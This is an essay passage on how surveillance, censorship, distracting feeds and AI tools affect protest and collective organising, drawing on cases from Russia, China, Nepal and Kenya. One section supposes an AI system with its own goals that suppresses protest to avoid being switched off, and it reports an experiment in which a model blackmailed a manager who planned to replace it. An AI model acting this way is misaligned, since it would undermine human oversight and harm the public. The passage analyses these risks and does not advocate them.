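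Owning part of the AI economy could give people an income that does not depend on a job. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well this way but still expect them to lose influence. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is less worrying for people who own shares in the new industry, because most of the aristocrats' wealth was in the old one. But a small shareholder has little say in what a company does.

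It also matters whether people own the asset or only receive payments from it. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend became a central issue in the 2018 election for governor, and a candidate who had promised larger payments won. Alaskans had no legal protection against the cut, but they could use their votes to punish the politician who made it.

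Kulveit and colleagues fear that redistribution will reverse the leverage people once had over their government, because a government that hands out most people's income has leverage over them. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a charge on the text that AI models process and produce, would pay for public services without solving this problem. It might preserve a small link between the state and its people, since it would apply only to final consumption, so revenue would depend partly on what people can afford to buy. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws before they lose their reasons for looking after citizens. A later government could still repeal them, and whether it would risk doing so depends on what the people who lost out could do in response.

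## How people organise despite these systems, and with them

People who lose out can use many of the same tools as the authorities. Organisers can use a group chat to move a meeting point in seconds, and a warehouse committee can use translation software to write to colleagues in five languages. Both tools lower T in the rule for joining. Posts that show how many others share a grievance raise the expected k. A clumsy attempt to stop people from organising can also raise G, as the ban on Budapest Pride seems to have done.

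Learning that others will act does not always encourage people to join them. Before a march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economists Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students who learned that they had underestimated the number became less likely to go, which is consistent with the free-rider problem. The march was legal and fairly safe at the time, so the students had less need of safety in numbers than people under a harsher government.

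### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

The best evidence that social media help people to protest comes from Russia and predates today's AI systems. In December 2011, people in many Russian cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) compared 625 cities to test whether VKontakte, the country's most popular social network, had made protests more likely.

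Cities where many people use a social network may differ from others in ways that also affect protest. To account for this, the researchers used the way VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mainly his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home joined next. A city that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore had more VK users in 2011. The number it sent a few years earlier or later made no clear difference to VK use.

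According to the original estimates, 10 per cent more VK users raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. The researchers later discovered that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct straight-line distances, the student numbers no longer predicted VK use well enough for the method to work. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, say this is because the two distances are almost perfectly correlated. They prefer driving distances, which give estimates of about 4.3 percentage points and 18 per cent.

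The new measure calls for some caution because it was chosen after the old one failed. But cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests, and the correction barely changed this simpler finding. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The corrected estimate is 4.3 points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 11.6, while a plain comparison of cities gives only about 0.5.

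Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK increased protest mainly by making it easier to coordinate. It does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government, since support was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users. The effect on protest was larger in big cities and appeared only above a certain level of use. In larger cities, protest was also less common where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. VK users could see that their friends were going to a protest, but television viewers cannot see what other viewers plan to do, which may be why West German television made no difference to protest in East Germany.

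The effect also depended on who ran the network. In December 2011 Russia's security service asked VK to close opposition groups, and Durov refused. He left the company in 2014, and owners close to the state have since taken control of it.

### China's block on Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-ins began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram without warning. Margaret Roberts, whose work on friction came up earlier, studied the consequences with Will Hobbs, she said in an interview on the website of Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre. After the block, anyone posting to Instagram from mainland China needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Some users attach their location to their posts, so Roberts and Hobbs could tell which of them were getting round the block.

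After China blocked Instagram, the number of people posting from the mainland fell from about 6,400 a day to about 3,400 in one sample, so slightly more than half of the users stayed. By the next day, VPN Express had risen from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

People who get a VPN to reach one blocked site can use it to reach others too. On the day China blocked Instagram, the rate at which people there created Twitter accounts rose by more than 600 per cent. These new users at first followed mostly entertainers and athletes, and they seldom mentioned politics in Hong Kong on their first day. By the second day they mentioned it about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages unrelated to Instagram, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway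 effect, as distinct from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people want to see it.

People who share their location may not be typical, and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China. Reading about Tiananmen also doesn't mean that someone will protest. Still, the results help explain why so few of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment took up free access to the uncensored internet. Those students had lost nothing they were used to. Similarly, according to an Open Technology Fund article, Instagram's users could have downloaded a VPN before the block but did so only afterwards. A crisis can also prompt people to get around censorship. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that people who went looking for news about the pandemic came across unrelated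 political information that could damage the government.

### Why sudden restrictions provoke more

Suppose finding and learning to use a VPN takes someone 10 units of effort, and a photo-sharing site is worth 12 units to her. If the government blocks the site overnight, she gets a VPN. If it instead slows the site down for a year, her friends gradually move to a domestic rival, and she follows them. By the time the government blocks the site, it may be worth only 3 units to her, so she does not get a VPN, which would also have given her access to other blocked sites.

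Blocking sites gradually keeps people from turning to a VPN only if they find substitutes for the blocked sites. If the government blocks three sites that are worth 4 each and have no good replacement, a VPN becomes worthwhile once the third is blocked, however gradually the government blocks them.

A sudden ban also affects everybody on the same day, so people know that others are angry about the same thing and whom they blame. A slow connection doesn't create this common knowledge, because each user may think her own phone is at fault. A chatbot also refuses each user privately, so we should expect less backlash against refusals than against shutdowns, even if both make organising harder.

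### Nepal in September 2025

On 4 September 2025 the Nepalese government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Discord, because the companies had not registered with the authorities. TikTok had registered and stayed online. The government said it wanted to make the companies answerable to Nepalese law, but many people believed it wanted to silence criticism. Because the motive is disputed, the block is not a clear case of suppression.

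The main grievances were older than the ban. About a fifth of young people in the labour force were unemployed, and so many Nepalis worked abroad that the money they sent home equalled about a third of the national economy. The same few elderly politicians had taken turns as prime minister for years. In the weeks before the ban, social media users had been sharing pictures of politicians' children with designer clothes and on foreign holidays, under labels such as "nepo kids". The ban then cut many families off from the apps they used to talk to relatives abroad, which gave people with little interest in politics a reason to be angry too. Proton, a VPN provider, reported that sign-ups from Nepal rose by several thousand per cent.

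On 8 September thousands of mostly young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police fired on the crowd, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted its ban on social media platforms the same night, but the protests grew. On 9 September crowds set fire to parliament, the supreme court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all. Because the largest protests came after the ban ended, anger at the killings probably explains them better than the ban does.

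Activists then used Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to discuss who should lead the country, on a server with more than 100,000 members. After long debates and several polls, the members favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for opposing corruption. President Ram Chandra Paudel appointed her interim prime minister on 12 September, after talks that included the army chief and representatives of the protesters. The polls gave those representatives a name to put forward, but it is an exaggeration to say that Discord elected her.

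Fewer than 8,000 people reportedly voted in the deciding poll, and nobody checked whether they were Nepali or real people. A few thousand fake accounts could have changed the result. The server's openness helped it grow within days but would have made it an easy target for the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

Moroccan protesters organised through an even larger Discord server a few weeks later. Their government stayed in power and promised more money for health and education. Discord evidently helps people gather, but the outcome depends on other things, such as whether the army will defend the government.

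### What organisers have done with AI

Few uses of AI by organisers are documented, and most accounts come from journalists or the organisers themselves. One of the clearest examples is from Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, when a developer built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT. It made the long legal text easier to understand by explaining how the bill would affect prices. President William Ruto withdrew the bill after protesters stormed parliament, but there is no evidence on how many of them joined because of the chatbot.

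The next year another Kenyan developer, Rose Njeri, built a website that let people send parliament a ready-made email objecting to the new tax bill. Police arrested her at the end of May 2025 and held her for several days. A court threw out the charges in June. The tool did not need AI, yet the authorities treated it as a crime, perhaps because it turned private irritation into objections that could be counted.

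Activists have also copied the authorities' methods. In August 2025 Politico reported that Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, was using AI to reconstruct the faces of masked American immigration officers and then searching for matching photographs online. He said he and his volunteers had identified at least 20 officers. Such reconstructions are partly guesses, so a mistake could expose a stranger to harassment.

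Organisers probably use AI for translation and drafting more than for any of the purposes above, but this leaves little trace because nobody records how a leaflet was translated. No study seems to have measured whether AI increased protest turnout or union membership. The nearest evidence comes from petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues. At the lower of the two rates they found, 10,000 conversations with an AI would produce about 1,280 extra signatures. Volunteers would need almost 1,200 hours to hold that many conversations. But the researchers paid participants, and many people would ignore a chatbot that contacted them unasked. A chatbot also can't promise to stand beside someone who joins a union, as a colleague can.

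### Acting together against an algorithm

Users and workers can also try to change how a company's software behaves. The drivers at Reagan National Airport did this by switching off their apps together. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when people coordinate their actions, or the data they provide, to influence a learning system.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. Suppose freelancers on a job platform want its software to associate an unusual character in a CV with a particular skill. They all insert the character and list the skill, and the software learns from their data. If it learns as well as the data allow, the chance that it will later make the association for a CV containing the character is at least

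1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α.

Here α is the group's share of the data, ξ is the share of other people's CVs that already contain the character, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those CVs point to a different skill. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, a group that supplies 0.5 per cent of the data succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time if one in 10,000 other CVs contains the character. If one in 500 does, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 60 per cent. A small group can therefore have a large effect if its members agree on a character that few other CVs contain.

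The researchers tested this on tens of thousands of real CVs, training a language model more than 2,000 times, and the results matched the theory closely. In a later study of music recommendations, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that fans controlling less than 0.01 per cent of the playlists used for training could, at best, increase a song's recommendations more than twentyfold by choosing where to place it. Both studies were simulations in which the companies did not fight back. A real company could read the group's public instructions and filter out the odd data. The formula also treats 500 freelancers and one person with 500 fake accounts the same.

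Workers can also pool information to find out whether they share a problem. In 2020, workers for the American delivery company Shipt sent their pay records to a text-message tool they had developed with a researcher at MIT. It showed that a new pay formula had cut the earnings of about 40 per cent of those who took part. Workers who might have put a bad week down to luck, or only suspected a pay cut, could now see that others had the same grievance.

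The people who build AI systems can also refuse to build them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments have little incentive to restrain powerful AI companies, and that researchers of collective action should pay more attention to those companies' engineers. Her main example is Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's role in it, and Google let the contract lapse. Reis acknowledges that such resistance seems to have weakened since. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with Israel. She proposes working with engineers on tools that help them reflect on the political effects of their work, but offers no evidence yet that reflection leads to action.

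### Who gains more from the same tools

The person in the earlier example joins when 4 is more than 2 plus her expected punishment, and being punished would do her 50 units of harm. If the police can punish 10 people and she expects 300 others to come, the total is about 3.7 and she joins. If both sides get better software, so that the police can punish 20 people and organisers can convince her that 600 will come, the total is still about 3.7 because the two improvements cancel out. But if automated fines make the risk the same in any crowd, better recruitment no longer makes her safer. The movement would have to make her care more about the cause, or get the penalty reduced.

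Other differences favour the state. Face recognition is most useful to someone with a register of the whole population and officers to send, while Skinner's volunteers had to search public photographs. An open call to protest reaches the police as well as supporters, but the police do not publish their watchlists. Mistakes also do less harm to the state. Police who stop a hundred strangers in the metro lose some time, while a movement that names the wrong person or spreads a false rumour may lose people's trust.

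Movements have the advantage when events move faster than officials can respond. Oli's government fell five days after it blocked the platforms, too soon for it to list the marchers and punish them individually. Volunteers also bring local knowledge and personal trust, which a government has to buy or fake. But in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that digital tools let movements attract huge crowds before they have learned to make decisions or change tactics together, so they often falter after the first big march. A government that survives the first weeks has time to go through the footage and messages.

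## Where the comparison with poverty and scarcity fails, and whether an elite is needed

The comparison with keeping people poor can mislead because it suggests that somebody is holding the population down on purpose. A government that goes through the footage of a march does want to prevent the next one, but a company whose video app keeps people at home in the evenings may have no view on marches. Poverty often wasn't imposed for this purpose either. The coal company at Matewan evicted miners to break a union, but nobody closed the Marienthal works or arranged the German banking calendar to keep people out of politics.

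The comparison also fails in more practical ways. Hardship and the newer means affect different parts of the rule for joining, in which G is the satisfaction of taking part, T the time and money it takes, k the number of others expected, q the chance of punishment and F the harm it would do. They differ in other respects too:

| Means | Part of the rule | Cost to the ruler | Visibility | Precision | How it can provoke revolt |
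|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | T rises; G may fall | Lost output and taxes | People feel it, but may not know who caused it | Low, unless jobs or food depend on conduct | A sudden, shared loss that people blame on rulers |
| Monitoring | q rises and may stop falling as k grows | Equipment and staff; people hide their views from the ruler too | Deterrence needs publicity, pre-emption does not | Down to one person, given a register of faces | The threat becomes a grievance, as in Budapest |
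| Distraction | T rises; G falls | Little or nothing | People see the content but not its political effect | High for tastes, low for politics unless someone aims it | Someone takes the entertainment away |
| Deployment controls | T rises for organisers; expected k falls; frozen accounts also raise F | Low for a chatbot's refusal, high for a shutdown | One user notices a refusal, everyone notices a shutdown | From one account to a whole country | A sudden block, or the exposure of an abuse, as in Zhengzhou |

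Hardship takes something away from people, so it is most dangerous to a ruler when it begins. Because distraction gives people something they like, the greatest danger comes when it ends. The people of Marienberg, for example, protested when officials came to remove their satellite dish.

### Why hardship costs a ruler more

A ruler who keeps people poor also keeps his own revenue low. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits, who steal what they can and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down as a dictator and steals regularly through taxes. Roving bandits leave people no reason to invest or produce. The stationary bandit takes a share of whatever people produce, so he gains by keeping the peace and providing public goods that make them more productive. Olson calls this an encompassing interest in his territory.

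Suppose a country produces €100 billion a year and its ruler takes 30 per cent. If hardship lowers output by a tenth, because people are ill, badly fed or badly taught, he loses €3 billion a year. If cameras could keep the population quiet for less than that, he would have a financial reason not to keep people poor.

Olson's argument depends on the ruler feeling secure. An autocrat who expects to lose power soon gains more by confiscating any asset that is worth more than the tax it would yield before he goes. If a factory is worth €10 million and yields €1 million a year in tax, a ruler would collect €20 million over 20 years but only €3 million over three, so one who expects to last three years gains more by seizing it. That ruler has little reason to worry about how hardship affects the workforce.

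Automation could have a similar effect on a perfectly secure ruler. If machines produced four fifths of the €100 billion, and poverty did not reduce the machines' output, the same fall of a tenth in people's output would cost him only €0.6 billion. Hardship would then be a cheaper way to control people, but he would also have less to fear from their strikes.

Distraction need not reduce output. Someone who watches two hours of videos after work is as productive the next day as someone who spent those hours at a union meeting, provided she gets enough sleep. The platform may also pay tax on its advertising. Distraction could reduce output later, since Italians who grew up with Berlusconi's channels did worse in numeracy and literacy tests, but a ruler would not notice for many years. A secure ruler would therefore prefer distraction to hardship if the two prevented mobilisation equally well.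 It is far from clear that distraction works, since West German television made people more content without making protest less likely.

### When a benefit explains something

Distraction would suit a ruler well, but that does not show that it exists because it suits him. To claim that it does would be to give a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. The political theorist Jon Elster attacked such explanations in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), where he criticised Marxists for explaining events by saying that they served the interests of capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* quotes his objection that these explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor".

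Elster distinguished two claims about institutions that benefit a dominant group, according to a summary on a philosophy blog, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012). The modest claim is that institutions often benefit such a group without anyone intending it and without the group realising where the benefit comes from. This is plainly true of some institutions. The more ambitious claim is that the benefit explains why the institution exists. Ranked feeds might fit the modest claim if they keep people away from politics and rulers have not noticed, but it would not follow that the feeds exist because they benefit rulers.

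Elster also thought that careless functional explanations were impossible to refute. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of notes from a University of Wisconsin graduate seminar, describes his point that a Marxist can explain any state action as serving an individual capitalist, the capitalist class or the capitalist system. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* adds that Marxists manipulate the time perspective, so that a measure that hurts capitalists today can still count as serving them in the long run. Someone who believes that rulers control people through entertainment can make the same mistake. They can argue that a government bans a video app to stop people organising or permits it to distract them, so neither decision could count against the theory.

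The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in a reply published the same year. He accepted that Marxists had not yet explained well how a benefit brings about the thing that produces it, but he saw no reason why they couldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the explanation could be that somebody wanted the benefit and acted to get it, or that a process like natural selection preserved whatever happened to produce it.

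Cohen also thought that a functional explanation can be justified before anyone has found the mechanism behind it. We could correctly say that giraffes developed long necks because these helped them to feed, even if we did not know how the neck's usefulness led to its spread. Elster (1983), in *Reply to comments*, saw this as their deeper disagreement, because Cohen believed that we can do without knowledge of the mechanism altogether. For evidence, Cohen would check whether the feature appears in parallel cases where it would be useful and is missing in those where it would not. A student at Wisconsin pointed out that such comparisons can mistake a correlation for a cause.

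Cohen's method gives different answers for ranked feeds and for police software. Ranked feeds are just as common in Norway as in much less free countries. If rulers' fear of protest explained why feeds exist, they should be most common where rulers have most to fear, so even Cohen's more lenient standard gives little reason to explain them by their usefulness to rulers. For police software, the pattern does fit that explanation. "AI-tocracy" found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition where there had just been more unrest. The mechanism is also clear, since police departments can decide to buy the software.

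### Three tests of intent

Documents are the best evidence that somebody intended to suppress collective action, but they seldom become public. Without them, it helps to ask whether a measure targets collective action, whether it follows unrest, and whether someone sacrifices something to carry it out, since people seldom do that for an effect they do not want.

| Measure | Aimed at collective action? | Follows unrest? | Does someone bear a cost? |
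|---|---|---|---|
| Red health codes in Henan | Yes, at depositors with a shared grievance | It followed their plans to protest | Officials risked punishment, and five got it |
| Fabricated posts in Zhanggong | Partly; the posts changed the subject but mostly praised the state | Some bursts did; most coincided with holidays, meetings or campaigns | Staff time in more than 200 offices |
| Police AI in Chinese prefectures | Partly; it also helps to catch thieves | Yes, mainly in the next quarter | Public money |
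| Engagement-ranked feeds | No; the formula has no term for politics | Nothing suggests it | No; the company profits |

The Henan codes are the clearest case, and the Communist Party's own findings confirm the result. Ranked feeds fail all three tests. Companies would keep running them for profit whatever their political effect, because advertisers pay the same for a viewer who later joins a march as for one who stays home.

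The tests can also give a false alarm. In February 2021, weeks after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Facebook began experiments that showed some users less political content. The change targeted politics, followed unrest and may have lost the company some viewing time. But Facebook said it made the change because users were tired of political fights, and it may also have wanted fewer quarrels with politicians and advertisers. In January 2025 it decided to recommend more political content again. The first decision could have reduced mobilisation as a side effect, and the second could increase it in the same way.

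"Unrest" also needs a narrow definition. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared six government and police systems and found that at least three had followed a security crisis, including the number-plate cameras that Flock Safety runs across the United States. Crime and terrorism can prompt such purchases as easily as protest can, so a measure of unrest should count protests specifically.

More seriously, cheaper technology makes the tests less useful. If an office can use a language model to flood a hashtag for a few dollars, nobody bears a noticeable cost, even though the purpose is the same as when tax officials wrote the posts by hand. And if a government stops protests before they start, there may be no unrest for its measures to follow. Cheap, early suppression could therefore fail two of the three tests, and researchers would have to rely on the first, which concerns whom a system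 selects. For example, a watchlist full of people who have no criminal record but once attended a rally is good evidence whatever it cost.

### A ruling elite

Comparisons with poverty usually assume that a ruling elite is the driver, but elites can have a free-rider problem of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Elster's view with the claim that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed people to hold wages down. To do this, each firm would have to stop hiring while extra workers would still bring in more than they cost. The firm would lose that profit, while its rivals would get most of the benefit of lower wages. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep hiring and leave the others to maintain the reserve army.

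This objection is weaker against Kalecki, who thought that firms oppose government spending, not that they refuse to hire. His point about business confidence does not require firms to agree, since each firm that loses confidence cuts investment for its own reasons. But he also wrote that business leaders sense by "class instinct" that lasting full employment is bad for them, which does not explain why any one firm would pay for a campaign against it. A few very large firms might, because free riding is less of a problem in small groups. Britain's construction companies solved the free-rider problem through the Consulting Association, a club whose blacklist was available only to firms that paid.

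A government can solve it more easily because it can raise taxes and give orders. The best-documented cases of AI-related suppression all involve an office with a budget and superiors to please. Such offices can also work against each other. The Zhengzhou officials may have thought they were protecting the party's interests, but the party decided the scandal was worse than the protest and punished them.

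### A firm with another aim

A firm may demobilise people while pursuing something else, such as more viewing time or fewer missed shifts. It would be just as willing to agitate them if that were more profitable. In the invented feed with the tenants' meeting, doubling the weight on replies put an angry post first.

Such a firm should be easier to bargain with than a ruler, because it does not care about the political effect. Deliveroo's system penalised riders who missed shifts because of a strike. The company could have excused absences on strike days and still discouraged people from booking shifts they did not intend to work. It would probably have refused if it had wanted to stop strikes, but otherwise the change would have made little difference to it.

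The cost of a similar concession on a feed is easy to estimate. In the example, a comedy clip held the tenant's attention for 1.5 minutes and the meeting notice held it for 0.2 minutes. If a law made the company replace one clip a day with a local notice, the company would lose 1.3 minutes of viewing per user per day. With 100 million users and advertising income of €0.10 per hour of viewing, it would lose about €79 million a year. A large company would fight such a law but could afford to obey it. A ruler who expects the meetings to remove him from power can't calculate what he would lose by allowing them in this way.

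### Competition that nobody directs

The bargain is harder to make if the firm has rivals, because a company that voluntarily shows notices of meetings may lose users to one that shows only comedy. Suppose two apps start with equal audiences. One keeps its users for longer, earns more from advertising and spends the money on attracting new users, so its audience grows by 20 per cent a year relative to the other's. After ten years it has about six times as many users. This can happen even if nobody at either company knows why people stay longer on the first app.

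According to the seminar notes from the University of Wisconsin, Elster had no objection to functional explanations of firms' behaviour in which competition weeds out the less profitable firms. The teacher adds in the comments that nobody need have chosen the surviving features in order to make money. It is therefore legitimate to say that feeds are absorbing because absorbing feeds are profitable. But competition has selected them for viewing time, not for keeping people out of politics. Any political effect they have is a by-product, and it would disappear if political organising became the best way to hold people's attention.

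Selection might also favour political quiet directly. Governments that keep their populations quiet may last longer, so today's governments may have media that quieten people, even if none chose them for that reason. But selection needs many competitors and many rounds, and there are only about 200 states, whose governments can last for decades and fall for many different reasons. Selection among companies by a government is more plausible. The founder of VKontakte refused to close opposition groups, and owners close to the Russian state later took control of the company. If a state regularly closes or takes over networks that help people to protest, the survivors will be those that don't help protesters. Even if each surviving company cares only about profit, the benefit to rulers would then partly explain why the country has those networks, but this kind of selection involves officials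 who intend the result.

### An AI system with goals of its own

The fourth possible driver is an AI system that demobilises people for its own purposes. No known case resembles this, and it requires several assumptions:

1. The system has goals that outlast a single task, and it makes plans to achieve them.
2. These goals conflict with what its operators or the public want.
3. It understands that people could switch it off or retrain it, and that this would prevent it from achieving its goals.
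4. It can influence what large numbers of people see, learn or do.
5. It expects collective action in particular to threaten it, and expects suppression to work better than hiding or cooperating.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues for a version of the third assumption. It says that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, because doing so is useful for most purposes. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more carefully for roughly the first four. It says that companies will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand their own situation, that it may be hard to give these systems the right goals, and that some may therefore try to gain power over people. Carlsmith first put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5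 per cent and later raised it to more than 10 per cent. These are one philosopher's judgements, and critics doubt that training produces stable, long-term goals.

Some experimental evidence supports the third assumption. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they read emails showing that a manager planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and the target was one manager rather than a protest movement.

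The fifth assumption needs its own argument. As long as a few engineers can switch an AI system off, it would need to deceive or obstruct them, and crowds would hardly matter. Collective action would threaten the system only if so many hospitals, banks and ministries depended on it that switching it off had become a political decision. The system would then have a reason to prevent people from demanding a shutdown.

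Even then, the AI system's motive would be to avoid interference. Any poverty it caused would be a side effect, for example if it used so much electricity that others could not afford any. Poverty might even make interference more likely, since hungry people who blamed the system would have a reason to demand its removal. It would do better to keep people comfortable, occupied and unsure how many others were worried. As long as it needed people to make chips and run power stations, it would also have something like the encompassing interest of Olson's stationary bandit.

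### What changes if no elite is in charge

An elite that demobilises people on purpose can adjust the pressure as the threat to it changes. Kalecki expected business leaders to accept public spending in a slump, when unemployment makes the masses restless, and to demand cuts in the boom that follows, when workers "get out of hand". He called this a political business cycle. A feed that distracts people only as a side effect does not become more distracting in the week before a general strike, or less distracting when people are close to revolt.

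An elite also fears revolt, and this fear has sometimes improved people's lives. Oman's sultan spent heavily on public services after facing a rebellion. Companies with competing video apps have no such reason to fund public services. Finally, an elite can split or concede. Soviet soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991, and Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill in 2024. Competition between apps has no leader who could call it off and no soldiers who could change sides.

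An AI system with its own goals would be more like an elite than a market, because it could adjust the pressure, anticipate revolt and perhaps make concessions. It is less certain that it could split into factions, because many copies of one model might all respond to an order in the same way, while soldiers differ in conscience and in how much they fear their officers.

Demobilisation that nobody coordinates should be weaker against a particular protest, because nobody aims it. Granovetter's crowd of 100, with thresholds from 0 to 99, illustrates how much aim matters. An authority can prevent the riot altogether by removing the person with a threshold of 0. If a video app instead keeps one random person at home, the chain breaks at that person's threshold, and on average about 50 people still riot. But if the app keeps ten random people at home, the chain breaks at the lowest threshold among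 them, and on average only about eight riot. An unaimed influence can therefore be nearly as effective as an aimed one if it reaches enough people. However, this crowd is unusually fragile. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, people who acted slightly out of character filled such gaps by chance.

Suppression that no elite directs may be harder to reverse, because there is nobody to bargain with. *From Democracies to Autocracies* offers a small comparison. Amsterdam developed its own software, SlimmeCheck, to detect welfare fraud, and shut it down after audits found bias. By contrast, the data from Flock Safety's cameras, which police forces search, belong to businesses, residents' associations and other customers in thousands of places. Nobody is clearly responsible for the whole network, and it has proved difficult to regulate. But a single authority that can end a system may instead keep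 expanding it, as Moscow has done with its facial recognition.

Governments have reversed harms that no one planned. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chemicals in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which none of the many firms making or using them had wanted to damage. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production across all firms, so no firm had to fear that its rivals would carry on. The same approach could work for feeds. Firms might resist it less than a ruler would resist a challenge to their power, since the firms would be defending only their profits. But such laws usually need public pressure, and people who have stopped organising are less likely to demand the rules that would help them start again.

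Undirected demobilisation seems a smaller threat than directed demobilisation to any one protest, but possibly a greater threat to the habit of organising. The first claim is better supported. The second rests largely on reasoning, along with evidence such as the finding that Italians who grew up with entertainment television were less likely to belong to associations.

### Effects that elites exploit without having designed them

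The drivers can also combine. An elite can benefit from a distracting app or a health code without inventing it, just as Mexico's ruling party could exploit poverty without creating it. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Moscow introduced Sfera, the system that later flagged activists in the metro, as a modern way to pay fares. China introduced its health codes to control an epidemic, and officials in Zhengzhou later used them for another purpose. In both cases, a system that failed the tests of intent when it began would have passed at least some of them later.

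This partly answers Elster's objection. In his modest claim, the beneficiaries do not realise where the benefit comes from. Once they do, they can act to preserve it. The benefit then explains why the system continues, though not how it began, and there are now people whose purpose it serves. So even knowing exactly who designed a system is not enough to tell whether it serves suppression now.

An elite's efforts to keep a system can show whether it values the system's political effect. It might keep funding a system that no longer serves its original purpose, or exempt the system from a law. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations store and share biometric data, but exempts the police and the intelligence services. The exemption for the police was at least deliberate, though fighting crime could also explain it.

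Often the elite does not need to act. A government that never regulates feeds may have noticed that they keep people quiet, or it may be short of time, wary of the companies' lawyers or committed to free speech. The tests cannot distinguish these reasons, because inaction requires no money or effort and follows no particular event. Outsiders may never know the reason unless somebody leaks the minutes of a meeting.
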